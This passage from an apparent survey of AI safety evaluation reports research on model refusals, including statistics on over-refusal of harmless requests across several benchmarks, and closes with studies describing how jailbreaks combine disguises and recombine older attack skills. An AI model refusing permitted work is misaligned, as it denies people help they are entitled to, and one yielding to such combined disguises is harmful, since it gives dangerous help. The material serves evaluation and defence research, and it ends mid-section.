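Neither instruction worked well with either model. Under the "harmless" instruction, Gemini refused most of the borderline combinations, which it should have answered. Under the "helpful" instruction, it responded to almost half of the unsafe combinations.

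The two models also differ in how the instruction combines with the content. For Gemini, switching the instruction from "harmless" to "helpful" divided the odds of refusal by 11 for safe content, 14 for borderline content and 8 for unsafe content. These factors are similar enough that an additive rule in log-odds is a fair approximation, as if the instruction had moved a threshold for refusal. For Qwen, the "helpful" instruction lowered refusals of unsafe content but raised refusals of safe and borderline content. No additive rule can fit this reversal on any scale. The instruction made Qwen both less safe and less helpful, which an evaluator would be unlikely to guess from its wording.

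### Failing to see or failing to combine

A model that answers a harmful combination of image and text may not have recognised what the image shows, or it may have recognised it but failed to conclude that the combination is harmful. Evaluators can distinguish these explanations with a text-only control, where they describe the image in words and ask again. If the model then responds safely, its difficulty was with the image.

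For *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 prompts of this kind, each with a text-only version. In one, the user asks "Should I drink all of this?" and includes a photograph of bleach. They tested ten models that were current in August 2024, and human annotators judged every response. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe responses to at most 1% of the prompts, while the seven open-weight models did so for 2.5% to 14.0%.

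Röttger and colleagues classed an average of 28.5% of the open-weight models' responses as "safe by accident", because the model misread the prompt, described the picture or asked what the user meant. For example, when a user announced a plan to eat the dishwasher tablets in a photograph, Salesforce's xGen-MM replied that it had no information about what the user was going to eat. A more capable model might understand the prompt and then encourage the user. An evaluator who counted only unsafe responses would therefore overestimate how well the model judges combinations.

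Röttger and colleagues ran the text-only control on two of the models. MiniCPM-V 2.6, a small open-weight model from China, gave unsafe responses to 7.3% of the prompts with images and 2.5% of the text-only versions. Its share of accidentally safe responses fell from 9.0% with images to 2.3% without them. GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of the prompts in both versions, but its share of accidentally safe responses fell from 5.5% to 0.5%. In 2024, then, much of the models' difficulty with these simple prompts came from reading the image.

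In Hindi, MiniCPM-V 2.6 gave unsafe responses to 36.5% of the "Should I…?" prompts, compared with 3.0% in English. Röttger and colleagues noticed that it began its responses with "yes" much more often in Hindi than in the other languages. GPT-4o gave no unsafe responses to these prompts in any of the 11 languages tested. There was no text-only control in Hindi, so the result does not show whether the language alone caused the problem or only its combination with an image.

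Many earlier tests could not show whether a model had missed harm in an image, because the text alone revealed it. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a safety classifier on four older sets of image-text prompts, first on the whole prompt and then on the text alone. In the set with the most harmful prompts, the classifier flagged 91.35% of prompts in the first run and 91.08% in both runs. The difference between these two figures was under one percentage point in all four sets. A model could therefore score well on any of them without looking at the images.

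Hu and colleagues confirmed this by training models for safety on text alone. After such training, LLaVA-1.5-7B (October 2023) responded safely to 96.4% of the prompts in SafeBench, one of the older sets. After three kinds of training with images, the figure was between 96.4% and 99.2%. Hu and colleagues then built a set of 2,241 prompts with harmless texts, so that a model has to use the image to recognise the harm. On that set, text-only training was clearly less effective than training with images. High scores on the older sets may so have led developers to believe that their models could judge combinations of text and image when they could only judge text.

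Evidence from newer models suggests that perceiving the image is no longer the main obstacle to responding safely. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in which the image and the question each seem harmless, then gave 13 models both the original prompts and text-only versions. All the models except LLaVA-1.5 date from 2025. Twelve gave fewer safe responses with the image than without it, but the largest gap was 13.8 percentage points, for Ovis2.5-9B (August 2025).

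The models also did poorly without the images. The 13 models responded safely to an average of 51% of the prompts with images and 58% of the text-only versions (calculated by adding the published gaps back to the scores). Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), for example, went from 54.9% to 63.2%. On average, putting the image into words lowered the failure rate only from 49% to 42%. A Gemini model wrote the text-only versions by merging the image and the question into one sentence, which may have made some risks less obvious. Even so, problems with vision probably don't explain the failures that remained without images.

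Images also led to over-refusal. Liu and colleagues included requests that sound alarming but are harmless in context, such as a violent idiom or a question about a game. All 13 models answered fewer of these requests when part of the context was in an image. Qwen3-VL-8B (October 2025) had the highest safety score of the 16 models in the main test, but it also refused harmless requests most often. Part of its safety score may come from a general tendency to refuse.

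Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied the same Qwen model more closely in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In a pilot test, it responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text expressed the harm and to 53.3% when the image did. The researchers then read 200 of its failures, half from prompts with a risky image and harmless text, and half from prompts in which each was harmless on its own. In 37% of these failures, the response showed no sign that the model had detected the risky element. In the other 63%, the model responded to that element but not to its implications for safety. In one case, it identified the pictured object as a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts.

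A model can detect a detail without mentioning it in its response, so the true share of failures that come from missing a detail may be lower than 37%. Together with the text-only controls, the count by Xiao and colleagues indicates that recent models fail more often at connecting image details with harm than at detecting them. Better image recognition would fix only a minority of the failures.

### Sets of harmless images

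Some harmful combinations consist entirely of images. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, collected 1,434 sets in which every image is harmless alone but the set is not. In one set, the pictures show scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest an overdose. The researchers added an equal number of harmless sets to catch models that infer harm from any series of pictures. Models then judged 574 of the sets, half of them harmful, labelling each as safe or unsafe.

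| Model or service | Harmful sets flagged | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 86.1% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (October 2025) | 45.0% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service (2026) | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 (April 2025) | 5.6% | 0.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made opposite errors. GPT-5.4 missed about a quarter of the harmful sets but rarely flagged a harmless one, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught nearly all of the harmful sets but flagged a third of the harmless ones. Their overall accuracies were similar, at 84.7% and 80.7%. Their accuracies also differed by only two to three points on two collections of single images, so the single-image tests did little to predict how differently the models would classify sets. Most of the other systems also erred mainly by missing harmful sets,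 and they missed more than GPT-5.4 did. The moderation service and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, missed the great majority of them.

The scores of the three largest models are probably too high, because Lv and colleagues used those same models to help label the sets. They accepted an automatic label only when all three models agreed, and human annotators checked the rest. The test may therefore include many sets that all three models were bound to get right.

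GPT-5.4 flagged 75.6% of the harmful sets when it received the images separately, but 58.5% when Lv and colleagues joined the same images into a single picture. They always joined the images for the moderation service, which normally checks one image at a time, so this may explain part of its low score.

Training can raise the low scores of small models. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,294 other sets, with short explanations of how the images in each set relate. It then flagged 92.0% of the harmful sets and 9.8% of the harmless ones, a better balance than any of the larger models achieved. The training and test sets came from the same process, though, so the result does not show how well the model would do with harmful sets of a different kind.

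### Aims that a model has to infer from text

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse a harmful aim that no single passage states. They used only text, so difficulties with vision could not affect the results. They started from 100 harmful requests in a standard collection. In the control condition, the document stated the aim outright. In the others, it contained only incomplete pieces of information, from which the model had to infer the aim. Every condition ended with the same neutral question. Some documents contained only this material, while others also included unrelated text, up to a total of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

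An automated judge scored the responses, and Fu and colleagues counted one as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the harmful aim. Partial help counted as safe, so the rates of unsafe responses are conservative. The 15 models date from July 2024 (GPT-4o mini) to December 2025 (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash). The average share of safe responses was:

| Length of document | Aim stated | Aim inferred |
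|---|---|---|
| Relevant pieces only | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| 16,000 tokens | 95.9% | 43.2% |
| 64,000 tokens | 94.5% | 41.9% |

Longer documents made safe responses somewhat less common, but having to infer the aim reduced them far more. The size of the problem varied widely between models. When the aim had to be inferred in the longest documents, GPT-5.2 responded safely in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on how the pieces were related, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 2% to 14%. Gemini 3 Flash was also the only model that often failed in the longest documents when the aim was stated, responding safely in only 55% of cases. The other 14 models scored above 90% with stated aims, but those scores gave almost no indication of how the models would respond when they had to infer the aim.

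GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, could evidently combine the pieces but did not reliably treat the result as something to refuse. Fu and colleagues tested whether it was losing track of the pieces by giving it documents with the same structure but harmless aims. It worked out the aim in 95% to 100% of cases, even in the longest documents. When documents of that length had harmful aims, it responded safely in only 40% to 53% of cases. Failing to refuse after combining the pieces was also the most common failure that Xiao and colleagues found with images.

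GPT-oss-120b, a larger model from the same release, responded safely more often when set to a higher reasoning effort. In the longest documents, its share of safe responses was 12% at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Fu and colleagues also examined GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning in documents of 16,000 tokens and found that the model combined the pieces without recognising the aim as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. An evaluator who measures refusals at one level of effort can thus learn little about refusals at another, and the difference between levels is greatest for the requests that require the most inference.

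Not all the pieces were harmless. In a separate check, another model found that no single piece stated the full aim in any of the 300 sets, but that at least one piece contained a safety-relevant cue in 161 of them (53.7%). For those sets, a model that followed the maximum rule might have refused because of that piece alone. Unlike the image-text combinations with two safe labels, the study therefore doesn't isolate harm that is invisible in every part. It compares an inferred aim with a stated one, rather than a whole with its parts.

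Safety training raised the share of safe responses but did not close the gap between stated and inferred aims. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Other researchers had designed the safety training methods, SafePath and STAR-1, for models that reason before they answer.

| Version | Unsafe responses, aim stated | Unsafe responses, aim inferred | Over-refusal |
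|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| With SafePath | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |

Both methods made the model fully safe when the document stated the aim. When the model had to infer the aim, 18% of responses were still unsafe after SafePath and 45% after STAR-1. Testing only stated aims would have revealed neither these unsafe responses nor the difference between the methods. Over-refusal, measured on a separate set of harmless prompts, rose from almost nothing to more than a third of responses. Much of the safety improvement may therefore come from the model refusing more often in general, rather than recognizing harmful aims better.

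## Harmful requests with harmless-looking features

A request for something dangerous can have features that make a model less likely to refuse it, such as a professional reason for asking, a dry technical tone or an instruction to reply in one word. The maximum rule cannot predict this effect because it uses the larger of the two refusal rates, so adding a feature can never lower the predicted rate. In the invented example near the start, the rule predicts that the model will refuse 80% of requests about the dangerous topic from professionals, but the model refused only 20%.

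Testing the feature alone does not help much, because models rarely refuse neutral requests, so the feature can't lower the refusal rate much. A drop from 80% to 20% cuts the odds of refusal by a factor of 16. If a feature has this effect on every request, and the model refuses 0.5% of neutral requests, the feature lowers that rate to 0.03%. An evaluator would need roughly 2,000 requests with the feature and 2,000 without it to detect the difference reliably. The effect is much easier to detect on requests that the model often refuses, but adding the feature to those requests already tests a combination.

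Monotonicity is weaker than the maximum rule and requires only that adding a harmful attribute never lowers the refusal rate. A monotonic model can still refuse less often when a request has a harmless feature, and sometimes it should, as when a pharmacist checking a prescription asks about lethal doses. A model that refuses less often because a request has become more harmful is harder to defend.

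### Risky wording and risky consequences

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, varied how alarming a request sounds separately from how much harm an answer could do. Each request in their benchmark has a background sentence, which gives the context and the user's purpose, and a question. The background can sound risky or not, and a full answer to the question can be harmful or not. In this scheme, the right response depends only on the consequences:

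| | Harmless consequences | Harmful consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Mild wording | Answer | Refuse |
| Alarming wording | Answer | Refuse |

The maximum rule predicts a refusal in every cell except the top left. The informative cells are the two where either the wording or the consequences seem harmful, but not both. "How to kill a Python process?" sounds violent but is a routine computing question. A question about robbing a bank in a video game sounds innocent, but a detailed answer might also help someone rob a real bank.

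The benchmark has 150 sets of four requests, on 15 topics from gene editing to lockpicking. The design is not strictly factorial, because GPT-4o wrote a new background sentence for each question. Pairing two fixed backgrounds with two fixed questions had produced unnatural requests. Some of the difference between cells may come from details of the new sentences.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The table converts their error rates for seven of the models into refusal rates:

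| Model | Refusals: mild wording, harmful consequences | Refusals: alarming wording, harmless consequences |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 83% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 82% | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 80% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on wording and neglect consequences, which they call "consequence-blindness". Their figures support a milder conclusion. A model that responded only to wording would refuse none of the harmful questions in the first column and all of the harmless ones in the second. All 12 models refused more often in the first column, so consequences counted for more than wording in each. Wording still mattered a good deal, since Llama-3-8B refused nearly two-thirds of the harmless questions with alarming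 backgrounds. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B refused only slightly more harmful questions than the standard version, but many more harmless ones.

The correct label for the second column is also disputable, because the background sentence can state the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues describe a policy under which OpenAI's models should refuse users who express a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. By that standard, some of the "over-refusals" may be correct.

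The researchers then built a set of 4,000 training examples in which a model reasons about consequences before it responds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on this set and on two others made from the same prompts, one with ordinary safety reasoning and one with the same responses without the reasoning.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals: mild wording, harmful consequences | Refusals: alarming wording, harmless consequences |
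|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| Trained without reasoning | 85.2% | 68.8% |
| Trained on safety reasoning | 80.5% | 55.0% |
| Trained on consequence reasoning | 83.3% | 53.2% |

Training on consequence reasoning cut harmful answers from 60.6% to 16.7% but doubled over-refusal. On XSTest, an older set of harmless prompts with alarming words, the same training reduced over-refusal, raising the share of prompts the model answered from 65.6% to 70.6%. The results may differ because an alarming word such as "kill" often has an innocent sense, whereas a background sentence about the user's purpose gives the model a reason for suspicion.

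### Sensitivity and readiness to refuse

Training can raise refusals of harmful requests by making the model better at telling harmful from harmless, or simply by making it refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. It starts from two rates: the hit rate *H*, which is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Two quantities follow:

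*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first, *d*′, is sensitivity, or how well refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, *c*, is the criterion, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily. A model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has *d*′ = 2.56 and *c* = 0. A model that refuses 97% and 25% has almost the same sensitivity, but its criterion is about −0.6, so it refuses more of the unsafe requests only because it refuses more readily overall.

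By these formulas, training Qwen2.5-7B on consequence reasoning raised its sensitivity from 0.37 to 0.89, so the model became better at separating the two kinds of request. But its criterion fell by more, from 0.46 to −0.52. Training on ordinary safety reasoning gave a sensitivity of 0.73 and nearly the same criterion, so most of the gain in sensitivity did not depend on reasoning about consequences specifically.

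*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied the method to system prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Within each family, some prompts were vague ("Be safety-first when responding"), some gave explicit conditions and some also specified what to do in doubtful cases. Thirteen models responded to the same requests under every prompt.

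The average criterion was 0.302 with the family of prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.553 with the family that emphasised answering. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse with the first family. Sensitivity varied less, and most differences in sensitivity between families were not statistically significant. After allowing for differences between models and levels of detail, the prompt family explained 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion and 8% of the remaining variation in sensitivity. More detailed instructions also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 for the vague prompts to 0.363 for the most detailed, but did not significantly change sensitivity.

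The change from 0.553 to 0.302 has a modest effect on refusal rates. At the average sensitivity of about 2.37, it would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

The ten open-weight models received 850 safety requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the effect on the criterion was still larger than the effect on sensitivity. But only eight of those requests were unsafe, so the three frontier models' sensitivity scores are very rough. The grading is also a weakness, because a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the responses, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses from the frontier models.

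A system prompt can also improve sensitivity, at least in a weak model. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, with and without a safety instruction. Without it, the model refused 22.7% of harmful requests and 21.4% of harmless ones, a sensitivity of almost zero. With it, the rates were 77.2% and 40.2%, and sensitivity was about 1. This is compatible with Gupta and Tanwisuth's result, because they compared different instructions and left the condition without a system prompt out of their statistical tests. Adding a first instruction may help a weak model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, while rewording it mainly changes how readily the model refuses.

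### One shift, different effects

A change in the criterion can look like an interaction between the system prompt and the topic. Suppose that a request seems dangerous to a degree that varies from one response to the next, following a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 around that request's average, *μ*. The model refuses whenever the apparent danger exceeds a threshold, *k*. The refusal rate is then Φ(*μ* − *k*), where Φ turns a distance back into a rate and so reverses *z*. The table uses invented averages and shows what happens when a new system prompt lowers the threshold from 0.5 to −0.5:

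| Request | Refusals before | Refusals after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless (*μ* = −2.5) | 0.1% | 2.3% | +2 points |
| Borderline (*μ* = 0) | 31% | 69% | +38 points |
| Clearly harmful (*μ* = 2.5) | 97.7% | 99.9% | +2 points |

The system prompt shifts every request by the same amount on the *z* scale, but in percentage points its effect is 17 times as large for the borderline request as for the other two. Log-odds also change unequally, rising by 1.6 for the borderline request and by 2.8 for the other two, so a logistic regression with enough data would show an interaction too. The effects of the system prompt and the topic add only on the *z* scale.

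An evaluator who tests a new system prompt only on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests would see almost no effect and could wrongly conclude that the prompt is safe to ignore. Borderline requests allow a much more precise estimate of the prompt's effect. If that effect is a shift in the threshold, the evaluator can add the estimate to the *z* value for any other topic. This won't work for every model. In the tests by Palaskar and colleagues, one instruction raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's refusals of some content and lowered its refusals of other content.

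The same pattern appears in real data. When Weidener and colleagues tried their four alternative system prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 41.7% and 61.7% of requests about ordinary human proteins. It refused every request about the two riskier kinds of target under all four prompts. They take this as a sign that Anthropic enforces its policy on risky targets largely independently of the system prompt. A refusal threshold that shifts with the system prompt would explain the figures equally well, because a rate of 100% cannot rise and may not visibly fall until the threshold has moved a long way.

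### Riskier targets for the same task

*RefusalBench* offers a direct test of monotonicity, because each set of three prompts keeps the task constant while the target protein becomes more dangerous. These are the refusal rates for all 19 models together and for eight of them:

| Model | Ordinary human protein | High-risk pathogen | Most tightly regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 models | 20.0% | 33.6% | 41.8% |
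| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Refusal rates rose nearly monotonically with the risk of the target. Six of the 19 models refused less often at some step up in risk, but only GPT-5.5's rate fell by more than 2 percentage points. Its 6-point drop could be due to chance, since each tier had 47 prompts. DeepSeek R1's reversal was a difference of one response out of 235.

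The size of the effect varies much more across models than its direction, so one model's response to the riskier target is a poor predictor of another's. Replacing a human protein with one from a high-risk pathogen raised refusals by 58 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for Grok 4.20, but by no more than 12 points for any non-Anthropic model except Grok.

A larger failure of monotonicity appears when the prompt also states a harmful goal. The 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse add such a goal to the same kinds of target as the riskiest tier. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 10.7% of the time on these prompts, compared with 42.1% on the riskiest tier. It was the only one of the 19 models to refuse less often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 17.0% to 96.0%. The grading also differed, with a panel of models judging the main benchmark and a program searching for typical refusal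 phrases in responses to the 15 prompts. But even counting only direct refusals in the main benchmark, GPT-5.4 Mini's rate on the riskiest tier is 27.2%, more than twice its rate on the 15 prompts.

The type of task can counteract the target. Weidener and colleagues report these rates for the four Anthropic models together:

| Task | Ordinary human protein | High-risk pathogen | Most tightly regulated |
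|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | 10.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing analysis code | 27.0% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Designing an enzyme | 83.6% | 100% | 100% |

Changing only the target of a structure prediction request from a human protein to a pathogen gave a refusal rate of 100%, and changing only the task to coding gave 27%. For coding with a pathogen, the maximum rule predicts 100% and the averaging rule with equal weights predicts 64%, but the measured rate was 35%. No additive rule can fit these results either, because switching from structure prediction to coding raised refusals for human proteins but lowered them for pathogens. The reduction in refusals that coding seemed to produce disappeared with the most regulated targets.

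This reversal rests on five coding prompts per tier, so it may partly reflect their wording. It also applies to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, rather than to the models alone. Weidener and colleagues leave open whether the low refusal rate for coding is a gap in the policy or a deliberate judgement that code is further removed from harm. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, refusing 97% of coding prompts and 57% of structure-prediction prompts across the three tiers combined.

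The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 shows how sensitivity and readiness to refuse can be hard to separate in a test. Refusals for human proteins rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while those for the most regulated targets stayed at 100%. Youden's *J*, the difference between the two refusal rates, therefore fell from 0.667 to 0.234. Weidener and colleagues describe this as a loss of discrimination, and the model did become less useful to biologists with legitimate requests. However, a lower threshold for refusing would by itself have the same effect on *J*, because refusals for the most regulated targets were already at 100%. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether Opus 4.7 is worse at telling the two kinds of target apart.

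### Personas and answer formats

Features that have nothing to do with harm can also change refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* asked 16 small and medium-sized open-weight models how people with a given identity would classify a text. The study covered 15 personas and three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. With nine phrasings of each question, testing every combination would have required a very large number of prompts, so the researchers drew 127,010 random combinations for each model.

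Every task was harmless, so every refusal was a false refusal. The models refused 1.4% of the time on logical inference, 5.6% on politeness and 14.7% on offensiveness. In the regression, switching from inference to offensiveness multiplies the odds of refusal by 64. Compared with an atheist persona, a Black persona multiplies the odds by 14, a White persona by 9 and a Muslim persona by 4. Because refusals are rare on the inference task, testing personas only on that task could easily miss an effect that is large on the offensiveness task.

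The effects also differed greatly between models. On offensiveness, adding a persona raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate by 14 points and Qwen1.5-32B's by 17. Several other models, including the later Qwen2.5-32B, refused almost nothing with or without a persona. Google's Gemma 2 models refused more often than the original Gemma models, so newer models did not always refuse less.

For some models, the answer format mattered as much as the persona. Qwen1.5-32B never refused the offensiveness task without a persona. With one, it refused 52% of the time when it could answer freely, but only about 0.3% of the time when the prompt told it to reply with just a label, a rate calculated from the study's overall figures. This harmless instruction removed almost all the refusals that the persona had caused. Llama-2-13B refused 74% of free-form requests but 87% of requests overall, so it must have refused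 label-only requests more often, about 94% of the time.

These rates probably include some answers that were not refusals. The study counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", or with "no" followed by a comma or a full stop. Some of the free-form prompts were questions such as whether a Black person would classify a text as offensive, and an answer that began with "No," would have counted as a refusal. This could partly explain the unusually high rates for free-form answers.

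### One message with two requests

To compute a refusal rate, a grader labels each response as either a refusal or an answer. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter to a landlord and, in the same message, asks how to get into the landlord's email account. The model should help with the letter and decline the rest. A grader could label that response a refusal because it declines one request, or an answer because it helps with the other, but neither label would show whether the model had handled both requests correctly.

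When a message contains a harmful request and a harmless one, recording a separate result for each shows whether the model handled both correctly, and gives a way to predict how it will handle the combination. Suppose a model, tested on each request alone, declines the harmful one 95% of the time and answers the harmless one 99% of the time. If neither request affects how the model handles the other, it will respond correctly to both in about 0.95 × 0.99 = 94% of cases. A second model with the same scores might refuse the whole message whenever it would refuse any part of it, and so never respond correctly to both. A grader who looks for any refusal would report a rate of about 95% for both models.

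This test requires three versions of each message: the whole message, the harmful part alone and the harmless part alone. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, describes a procedure that could produce the harmless part. A language model removes the harmful content from a query and keeps everything else, and the researchers then check that GPT-4o answers what remains.

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used prompts with two aims as training data. They had noticed that a model's responses to purely harmful prompts were usually safe but often useless. More than 30% got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 did not improve the best ones. They attributed this to the prompts themselves, since a purely harmful request leaves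 little that a model can safely help with.

Huang and colleagues' method, MORA, takes prompts that yield unhelpful responses and has a language model merge each with an ordinary request. The model in training then responds several times to each merged prompt. Huang and colleagues keep only prompts that produce both safe and unsafe responses, and they favour those with the widest gap in helpfulness between the best safe response and the worst unsafe one. Training pushes the model towards that safe response and away from the unsafe one. Training therefore rarely rewards a blanket refusal, because a more helpful safe response usually exists.

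In one comparison, Huang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on safety and helpfulness data together. When trained with MORA, the model gave harmless responses to 96.5% of harmful prompts and won 79.1% of comparisons on helpfulness. The competing method with the best average of the two scores reached 94.0% and 70.1%. This suggests that learning from merged requests reduces the conflict between the two goals. But the final tests used separate sets of harmful and ordinary prompts, with no messages that combined the two kinds of request, so they do not show whether the trained model would help with the letter and decline to help with the email account.

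### Partial answers and safe completions

Many single requests also call for a partial answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) distinguishes five types of response: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Most studies reduce such a scale to two categories, but they draw the line in different places. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) first uses four labels, then counts "partial refusal" as refusal and "partial compliance" as compliance. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) looks at requests that have both an innocent and a harmful interpretation. It counts a response as over-refusal if the model withholds help with the innocent interpretation, even if it helps in some other way. When a response mixes help and refusal, the grader must choose the label that best describes its main stance.

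One of GPT-5's responses shows how much the choice of grading method matters. Yuan and colleagues gave it the neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks material that o3 had answered in full. GPT-5 apologised, withheld the currents and resistances, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. *No for Some, Yes for Others* would count this as a refusal, because its phrase search would match the opening "Sorry". The response fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's category of "safe help", which their signal detection analysis treats as not refusing. Combining single-attribute results from studies that grade responses so differently could create an apparent interaction that comes entirely from the grading.

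Two models with similar refusal rates can also differ widely in how often they comply fully. On the riskiest tier of *RefusalBench*, MiniMax M2.7 refused 14.0% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.0%. MiniMax complied fully in 64.7% of cases, while Gemini complied fully in 16.2% and partially in 64.3%. Partial compliance may still be unsafe. Among the nine models that often hedged and helped, only 32.4% of the partial answers on this tier cited safety policy, possible misuse or biological risk. The rest left something out or added caveats for other reasons, and may still have included the dangerous details.

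OpenAI's safe-completion training makes partial answers an explicit option. Before the reinforcement-learning stage described earlier, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. The policy behind the training used to call for refusing any request for advice on wrongdoing, but the test is now whether the response would make harmful action materially easier. A model may therefore describe common methods of car theft in broad terms.

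Yuan and colleagues compared two models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The models were matched except that one was trained to refuse and the other was trained on safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. On prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the other model. The reviewers found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

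GPT-5 also did better than o3, with safety scores 9 points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the method. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, but only 14.7% of GPT-5's. Refusal rates and simple safety rates don't measure this difference in severity.

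## Combined disguises and training on combinations

Some users disguise a harmful request by adding harmless-looking features, to get an answer the model would otherwise withhold. Security researchers call such a prompt a jailbreak, and many jailbreaks combine several of these disguises. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that most disguises are weak alone and that in pairs they may reinforce, interfere with or cancel each other. Developers can't train or test a model on every combination, so it matters a lot whether new jailbreaks are made of familiar parts.

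### A dictionary of old parts

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks are "largely recombinations of adversarial skills from previous attacks". A skill is a single tactic that different attacks can reuse. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, then compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, called primitives. Language models wrote a readable description of each primitive.

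The compression relies on sparse dictionary learning. In its standard form, the method represents each item as a list of numbers, *x*, and approximates it by a weighted sum of dictionary entries *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. It chooses the weights *w*ₖ to minimise

‖*x* − Σ *w*ₖ*d*ₖ‖² + λ Σ |*w*ₖ|

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the item. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so each item gets a short description. Raising λ makes the descriptions shorter but less accurate.

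To test the hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct the skills in later ones. They gave each reconstruction an explainability score for how well the chosen primitives account for the new skill, and counted the primitives it needed. According to the project's summary, a new skill needed five to seven primitives on average. As the dictionary drew on more attacks, the explainability score rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, which the researchers interpret as a sign that later attacks contain less and less that is new.

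The rise is weak evidence by itself, because a larger dictionary will usually fit better. The levelling off is more informative, but it could have other causes. Attack papers often build on one another, and a pipeline that describes old and new attacks in the same general terms will make them look alike. The dictionary is also very flexible, with about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from 397, before any choice of weights.

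### From describing an attack to predicting a response

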